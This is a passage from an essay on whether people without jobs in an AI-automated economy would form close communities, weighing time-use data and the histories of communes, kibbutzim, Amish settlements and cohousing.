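He expects people to stop meeting because work and higher education will lose their point. He made many of his friends by writing free software and asking strangers in chat rooms for help with his computer. A teenager today would ask an AI model instead, so "we no longer need each other". Brink Lindsey also thinks friendship grows from need, but he believes people can deliberately recreate that need.

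The diaries partly support Borretti on this point. In 2025 Americans spent an average of 101 minutes a day with colleagues or customers and 33 minutes with friends, neighbours and acquaintances, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by sex and household composition*. The first average includes people with no job. People who live alone would lose the most company if jobs disappeared, because colleagues and customers accounted for nearly half of the time they spent with others.

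However, time with colleagues is not the same as friendship, and unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends. Americans also spend four hours a day with family in their own household, and that time does not depend on a job. West Enders made their friends as children in the street, and the Ju/'hoansi and the Agta met because they lived a few metres apart. Borretti is right about adults who move to a city alone and meet people through work, but he describes a recent way of making friends as if it were the only one. He also asks what cities are for if nobody has a job. Praxis Nation starts from the same question and expects people to regroup in tribes, so the end of city jobs is not by itself a reason to prefer either forecast.

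Borretti's argument that people will prefer entertainment to each other has the strongest support. He says the alternatives to seeing friends keep getting better, cheaper and more convenient, and many people already go to work and then watch videos. Solitary leisure has doubled since 1965, people without jobs spend most of their extra leisure watching television, and young men's gaming time has grown by more than their free time. But people who live with others kept their shared leisure for half a century, even as television went from a few channels to endless video. Entertainment seems more likely to fill new free time than to replace time with the people one lives with.

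The evidence is weakest for Borretti's claim that people without work will be dull. He quotes the political theorist Gregory Conti, who thinks that without struggle people will have "little of note to say to one another". The claim has some support, since early retirement seems to lower scores on cognitive tests. But the Ju/'hoansi told stories about people they all knew and West Enders talked about weddings and old times, and neither group needed careers to be good company. Borretti imagines a generation with almost no education, but a society that no longer needs workers could still teach its children to read, play music and argue.

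His most persuasive argument is that older people could rely on friends they made at work or university, but those friends would drift apart and die, and the next generation would not have those places to make friends. Researchers cannot test this by studying today's retirees, because nearly all of them made their friends in a world where people had jobs.

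## Communities founded on purpose: communes, kibbutzim and cohousing

Borretti worries that people without jobs or universities would have nowhere to make friends. They could create such places themselves, as Americans have done by founding communes since at least 1663. A *commune* is a group of people, most of them unrelated, who choose to live together on shared property for the sake of an ideal.

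Very few people live in communities founded on purpose. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (2006), Bader, Mencken and Parker found 550 North American groups in directories from 1995 and 2000. Those they could trace had 18 members on average, barely enough for a village-like community. By one estimate, another 700 groups refused a listing. If all 1,250 groups averaged 18 members, they had about 22,000 members in total, or fewer than one for every 10,000 Americans. The directories leave out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant group whose members own their property in common.

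### Sacrifice in nineteenth-century communes

Many communes fail early, and secular ones fail sooner than religious ones. In a study of 143 American communes that existed between 1776 and 1900, cited by Bader and colleagues, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years but only 17% of the secular ones did. In the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter's sample of 30, every commune that lasted 25 years was religious.

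In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler recorded what 83 nineteenth-century communes demanded of their members. Some banned meat, alcohol or tobacco, many made members hand over their property, and the Shakers gave up sex. There are few reliable records of their working hours, but most of these groups lived by farming or making things together. This gave every commune the same problem, because members who skipped work still ate at the common table.

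Sosis and Bressler tested the theory that sacrifice solves this problem by screening out uncommitted people. A commune cannot tell from an interview whether an applicant will work, but it can require members to give up sex or tobacco, which true believers will do and people who only want free meals will not. The remaining members can trust one another to do their share, so the commune should last longer. Economists and biologists call such a sacrifice a *costly signal*.

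Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but stricter secular communes did not. This is a problem for the theory that strict rules help communes last by putting off loafers, since they should put off loafers in secular communes too. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggest that secular members expect a better life now and can see whether they have got it, whereas religious members expect their reward after death. Strictness may also be as much a result of commitment as a cause of it, because a leader can ask more of people who are already devoted.

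### Land, size and age in modern communes

Bader and colleagues doubt that religion itself keeps communes going. Of the 454 communities they could trace, 85 (19%) broke up between 1995 and 2000. They could not trace another 96. If all of those broke up too, a third of the original 550 failed within five years.

Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, only three things clearly mattered to a community's survival. Communities that owned their land had two and a half times the odds of surviving, and older and larger communities also did better. Shared meals, a joining fee, pooled income and a rural location made no clear difference. Neither did religion, although 86% of the religious groups survived, compared with 78% of the others.

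Bader and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong about religion, which overstates their evidence. Religious groups had about 1.8 times the odds of surviving before the adjustment and about 1.5 times after it. Only 233 communities, about half the sample, had complete enough records for the adjusted comparison, and a difference like that is hard to tell from chance with so few. The data also barely test the costly-signal theory, because a joining fee is a much smaller sacrifice than celibacy.

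### Equal shares in the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutzim are the largest modern experiment of this kind outside the churches. Young socialists from eastern Europe founded the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910. In 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with 120,000 members, or 2.6% of Israel's Jewish population (Abramitzky 2007, *The Limits of Equality*). Most had between 200 and 600 members, about the size of a large village.

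For most of the century every member received an equal share of the income, whatever they earned. In return, the by-laws required members to give the kibbutz their "full working power". Many took turns in the dining hall or kept services running on the Sabbath, on top of their regular jobs. Since hard workers earned nothing extra, members relied on social pressure to keep people working. A veteran of Degania recalled that nobody said a word to a man who shirked, but the atmosphere around him at dinner made him leave the next morning.

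Ran Abramitzky, an economist at Stanford, explains equal sharing in the kibbutzim as insurance. In the early years malaria could keep half the workers in bed, and the young founders could not know who would fall ill or turn out to be gifted. Later they knew, and the gifted could earn more elsewhere.

His model shows when abler members stay. Suppose half the members could earn 100 a month outside and the other half 60. Equal shares give everybody 80, so the abler half lose 20 by staying. If the kibbutz also owns houses, a factory and a swimming pool worth at least 20 a month to each member, and leavers cannot take any of it, the abler members do at least as well by staying. If this common property is worth only 10, equal shares come to 90 with the property included, and the abler members leave unless the kibbutz raises their total to 100. That leaves 80 for the others, so shares are no longer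 equal.

Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that on leaving "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Outsiders who wanted to join had to complete a long trial period, which kept out people who hoped to live off the other members, much as strict rules did in the communes.

### The crisis of the 1980s and unequal pay

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge members' flats so that children could live with their parents instead of in separate children's houses. High inflation made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation, linked debts to prices and raised interest rates, which left some kibbutzim owing far more than they could pay. Until then richer kibbutzim had guaranteed the debts of poorer ones, but new rules ended that.

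How badly a kibbutz suffered in the crisis depended largely on when it had borrowed and how its finance officers' bets turned out. The crisis is therefore a useful test of how wealth affects a community, though bad management surely explains some of the losses. Among 184 kibbutzim, Abramitzky found that the wealthier ones stayed more equal. A kibbutz of average wealth had about a 14% chance of keeping full equality, compared with about 26% for one that was one standard deviation richer. Socialist conviction also helped preserve equality, but less than wealth did, and it did not affect how many people left.

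More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, and the better educated and more skilled were the most likely to leave. A review of Abramitzky's later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, cautions against generalising from those twelve years to the movement's whole history.

Most kibbutzim responded by letting members keep much of what they earned, while still supporting those who earned little. Israelis call these *renewing* kibbutzim, and there were 192 by the beginning of 2010, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*. Getz and Goldemberg (2026), in *Communal and Interwoven Kibbutzim*, found only 26 fully communal kibbutzim at the end of 2025, and seven more in which older members still share while new ones live on their own pay. These 33 make up 12.5% of all kibbutzim. There had been 39 five years earlier. Eight were debating whether to change, and four had already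 decided to.

The kibbutzim still attracted people after many of them introduced unequal pay. The Taipei Times (2010) reports that their population grew from 115,300 to nearly 127,000 in five years. Some of the newcomers had left as young people, including a woman who returned to Kibbutz Hulda as soon as it privatised, because she could keep her standard of living and have the community too. But many of the "renewing" kibbutzim, which have unequal pay, have closed their dining halls, while nearly all the communal ones still serve lunch and more than half serve dinner on Friday night.

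### Life in a kibbutz today

Palgi and Orchan surveyed 1,963 kibbutz residents in February 2026 (*Public Opinion Survey in the Kibbutzim*, 2026). Two-thirds were satisfied with kibbutz life in general, and 73% thought members would come together to help someone in distress. Only 47% were very satisfied with relations between people, and about a third reported tension and quarrels.

People in communal kibbutzim were more confident than those in renewing ones that their kibbutz would look after them in illness, old age or money trouble. They also reported more tension. People who depend on each other may have more to quarrel about, but the survey can't show that dependence caused the tension.

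Pensioners were more satisfied than people of working age on every point. Of the people surveyed, they come closest to villagers with plenty of free time, so this gives some support to the popular claim. But those who disliked the life had decades to leave, and many pensioners still work. Two-thirds of the respondents had a job and more than half were 66 or older, so at least a third of the older group must still work.

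### The Amish

The Amish, a Protestant group that drives horse-drawn buggies, show that small communities can grow fast in a rich country. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, up 32% since 2017. They live in 3,285 church districts of 20 to 40 households, or about 128 people each. In the past year they founded 43 new settlements, and no existing ones dissolved.

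Almost all of the growth comes from Amish families, who have five or more children on average. At least 85% of those children join the church as adults, while only a few outsiders have ever joined. The growth is therefore good evidence that such a community can keep its own children, but hardly any evidence that laid-off office workers would want to move in.

The Amish do not have an easy life either. In one Amish farming community in Ontario, men who wore pedometers averaged over 18,000 steps a day and women over 14,000. The men reported more than 50 hours of moderate or vigorous physical activity a week. The Amish also turn down many machines that would save them work, partly because a family that can bring in its harvest alone needs its neighbours less. Brink Lindsey has a similar view of what holds people together.

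Families start new settlements to find cheap farmland or work in a trade, or to live in isolation or near relatives. Some move to get away from a quarrel in their church, much as the Ju/'hoansi moved to another waterhole to get away from quarrels.

### Cohousing

Communes, traditional kibbutzim and Amish settlements all grew up around hard shared work, so light work cannot have created them. Medieval villagers also managed common fields. Cohousing is the main modern form of intentional community without shared production.

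In cohousing, people own or rent private homes, each with its own kitchen, grouped around a common house where they can eat together. They plan and run the place themselves. Cohousing began in Denmark, where residents moved into the first development in 1972, and the first American one opened in California in 1991. A typical community has 20 to 40 households, like an Amish district. Residents support themselves with jobs or pensions and give the community perhaps a few hours a month for cooking, gardening, repairs and meetings.

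Cohousing is therefore the best evidence that neighbours can keep up village-like ties without working hard together. But it still requires some shared work, such as cooking for forty people, and it has not spread far. Fewer than 200 American communities were operating by the early 2020s. At 30 households each, that is under 6,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households.

Residents usually report more support from neighbours and less loneliness than other people. Most of the studies are small surveys of people who chose to live this way, so residents may have been more sociable and less lonely to begin with, and those who disliked it may already have moved out. There is little evidence on how many residents leave. The closest figures are Bader and colleagues' survival rates for whole communities, since three-quarters of the communities they studied pooled no income. Over the five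 years, 84% of the communities that pooled no income survived, against 83% of those that pooled it. Cohousing residents often own their homes and land, which should help their communities last but also keeps out people who can't afford to buy.

### Would an income without a job have saved them?

Someone who expects village life to return could reply that most of these communities had to earn a living, and that many broke up or changed because they couldn't earn enough. If machines did the work and everybody had an income, they would no longer have that problem.

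Money and free time do seem to help these communities last. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal, and in the 2026 survey their residents rated almost everything more highly. Red Mountain in California, one of the communes in Bader and colleagues' study, folded when the land under it was sold, and more money might have saved it. Another closed because personal and family demands kept key members from taking part, so more free time might have saved it. But neither would have done much for a Colorado group that blamed poor leadership, a transient membership and the lack of any way to settle disputes.

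Abramitzky's model also shows why a state income would not keep people in a kibbutz as its common property did. Members lost the property if they left, but they would keep the income. If everybody in the example above received an extra 50 a month, the abler members would still be 20 a month better off outside.

The end of well-paid jobs would matter more. If nobody could earn more than anybody else, talented members would have no better-paid work to leave for, and even a poor kibbutz could share equally. But Abramitzky explains sharing as a form of insurance, and people with the same secure income have little to insure each other against, so fewer would need to join such a community.

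The kibbutzim hint at what people do when that need fades. In the 2026 survey, 73% of residents were satisfied with their standard of living. Support for privatising all services, including education and health, had risen from 30% in 2003 to 52%.
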